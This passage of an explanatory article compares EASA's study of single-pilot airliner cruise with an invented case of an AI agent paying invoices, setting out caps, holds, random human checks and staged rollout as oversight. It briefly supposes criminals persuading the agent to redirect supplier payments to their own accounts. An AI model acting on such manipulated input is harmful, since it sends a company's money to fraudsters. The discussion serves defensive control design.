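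A different kind of check is therefore usually safer than a second model. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend letting the model propose actions while a separate system decides which to allow. For example, a fixed rule that blocks payments above £10,000 applies however persuasive an invoice is, although it can't distinguish genuine invoices from fake ones.

Aviation regulators are still working on their own rules for AI. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was moving from general proposals towards requirements for particular uses.

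### One pilot at the controls

EASA has studied a proposal to remove a human check from airliners by letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, with extra automation to compensate. Rules now require at least two pilots on large airliners, and long flights often carry three or four so they can take turns resting. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, asked whether the arrangement could be as safe as today's. They drew on experiments in A320 and A350 simulators, a survey of pilots, interviews with manufacturers and earlier research.

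| What the second pilot does | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Notices that the other pilot is ill or asleep | A colleague took 90 seconds on average in an earlier simulation. No available sensor could detect every kind of impairment |
| Checks decisions and actions | Software might check some predictable tasks, but not all |
| Shares the work | The lone pilot's workload could become high during a complicated failure |
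| Takes over in an emergency | Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes |
| Allows the other to leave the seat | Healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours, and a period alone could last two and a half |

In one simulated medical emergency, a lone pilot chose the wrong diversion airport and corrected the choice only after the other pilot returned. In the fatigue experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

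A second pilot is hard to replace partly because they can notice so many kinds of problem in the other pilot. They might see sweating, a change in skin colour or an odd command, and can ask what is wrong. A camera that tracks eyelids may detect drowsiness well but miss confusion. A system that looks for strange commands would not help during a long stretch of cruise when the pilot has none to give. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they would usually notice a problem later than a colleague in the next seat, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

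Some results supported the proposal. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not a period with one pilot had just been cut short. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started. A sudden loss of cabin pressure would be harder to handle. At 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only about 15 to 30 seconds without oxygen, so a sleeping pilot would have to wake up and put on a mask in that time.

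In June 2025 EASA concluded that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that flying with one pilot at the controls was as safe as flying with two. This leaves open whether it would be less safe. Rutten and colleagues could not judge how well manufacturers' planned systems would work because the manufacturers had not given them details. EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove the second pilot, and said new cockpit technology must first be shown to help on flights with two pilots. Airlines could then learn how often the technology misses something while a second pilot is still there to catch it.

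The expected savings also depended on using the freed margin to fly some long routes with fewer pilots. Rutten and colleagues expected little financial benefit unless regulators also let pilots work longer shifts, and they found no sign that regulators would. Pilots would then have had less rest, as well as no second pilot at the controls.

### How manufacturers and pilots responded

Before the study ended, the international association of aircraft manufacturers had urged ICAO to plan for flights with one pilot at the controls during less critical periods, according to Fortune (2022). Airbus said it was studying the use of one pilot during cruise, not for whole flights. An industry source told Reuters that an A350 used this way would have extra automatic protection against fire and engine failure (Aviacionaldia, 2023).

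Christian Scherer, head of Airbus's commercial aircraft business, said that one pilot or none was "effectively the same thing", because the aircraft would have to take over if the only pilot became ill (AVweb, *ALPA President Blasts Airbus-Driven Single-Pilot Initiative*). He is right about illness, but a healthy pilot can still notice when the automation is wrong, so the two are not equally safe.

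EASA had hoped to allow single-pilot cruising as early as 2027, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*. In January 2025, it postponed its decision until 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After a study, it paused work on the rules until cockpits have systems for managing workload, monitoring pilots' health and detecting security threats, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*.

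The pilots' international federation, IFALPA, argued that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but cannot make up for the loss of one pilot. Pilots have jobs at stake, just as manufacturers have aircraft to sell. *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Rouwhorst, 2025) lists IFALPA and the manufacturers Airbus, Dassault and Embraer among the organisations that its researchers consulted.

### An invented example: an AI agent that pays invoices

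The same reasoning applies to a small office process. In this invented example, a company pays 200 invoices a day, worth £2,000 each on average. Two managers approve every invoice, and the bank then holds the payment for 24 hours. The company now wants an AI agent to read the invoices and pay them immediately.

Before removing anything, it lists what each safeguard did.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Once the agent takes over |
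|---|---|---|
| First approval | Catch typing slips and wrong sums | Mostly vanishes |
| First approval | Confirm that the company ordered and received the goods | Remains |
| Second approval | Catch what a tired first manager overlooked | Mostly vanishes, but the agent may misread every invoice of a certain kind |
| Second approval | Stop a dishonest employee from paying themselves | Remains |
| Second approval | Keep another person informed about spending | Remains |
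| 24-hour hold | Leave time to cancel a mistaken or fraudulent payment | Remains |
| 24-hour hold | Keep one fault from sending out many payments before anyone notices | Becomes more important |

At three minutes each, the approvals take 20 hours of managers' time a day. The 24-hour hold causes almost no trouble, because most suppliers allow 30 days for payment. It is the safeguard the company has least reason to remove, though it looks wasteful because nobody does anything during it. The company can use that time to automatically notify each supplier of the payment and compare the day's total with the usual amount.

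Payment caps can limit the damage from a fault or fraud. The bank could refuse to send more than £20,000 a day to new or recently changed accounts unless two people approve. If criminals persuaded the agent to replace every supplier's account number with their own, they could steal at most £20,000 a day instead of £400,000. The cap would not stop the agent from paying the right suppliers twice, so the company also needs a limit on total payments. The bank must enforce both limits so that the agent cannot change them.

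Random human checks can reveal faults that affect many payments. If managers examine ten invoices a day and a fault affects one in five, they have an 89% chance of seeing an example on the first day. If it affects one in a hundred, the chance is only about 10% a day but rises to 87% over 20 working days. The checks would probably miss a single forged invoice, because managers examine only one in twenty. Managers should decide on each invoice before seeing the agent's decision, so that it does not influence them.

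Checking the invoice against the original order, the warehouse's delivery record and the name on the bank account would help more than having a different model review the agent's work, because both models might accept the same well-made forgery. A dishonest employee who can edit those records could defeat either check, so two people should still approve any new supplier or change of bank details.

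Kasneci and Kasneci suggest automating low-risk actions, asking a person to confirm medium-risk ones and requiring independent verification for high-risk ones. If 20 invoices a day are risky enough that two people must spend five minutes each on every invoice, and the ten random checks take five minutes each, people spend about four hours a day on approval instead of 20 hours. A monthly list of payments, sent to the managers who used to approve them, would keep them informed about spending.

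The company can remove the old safeguards in stages:

1. For a month, the agent only recommends decisions. Both managers continue to approve invoices without seeing its recommendations, and the company studies every disagreement.
2. The agent approves invoices below £1,000 from regular suppliers. The hold, the caps and the random checks apply from the start.
3. If the checks find no more errors than before, the company raises the limit gradually.
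4. It considers shortening the hold last, and only for payments to accounts it has used before.

The company should decide in advance what would send the process back to the first stage. For example, a new version of the model or new software for reading invoices could send it back for a week. If managers could spare only half the time that full approval takes, they would clear 100 of the 200 invoices that arrive each day. After ten working days, 1,000 invoices would be waiting, and a new invoice would wait ten working days for approval. The company has 30 days to pay, so it could still pay that invoice on time.
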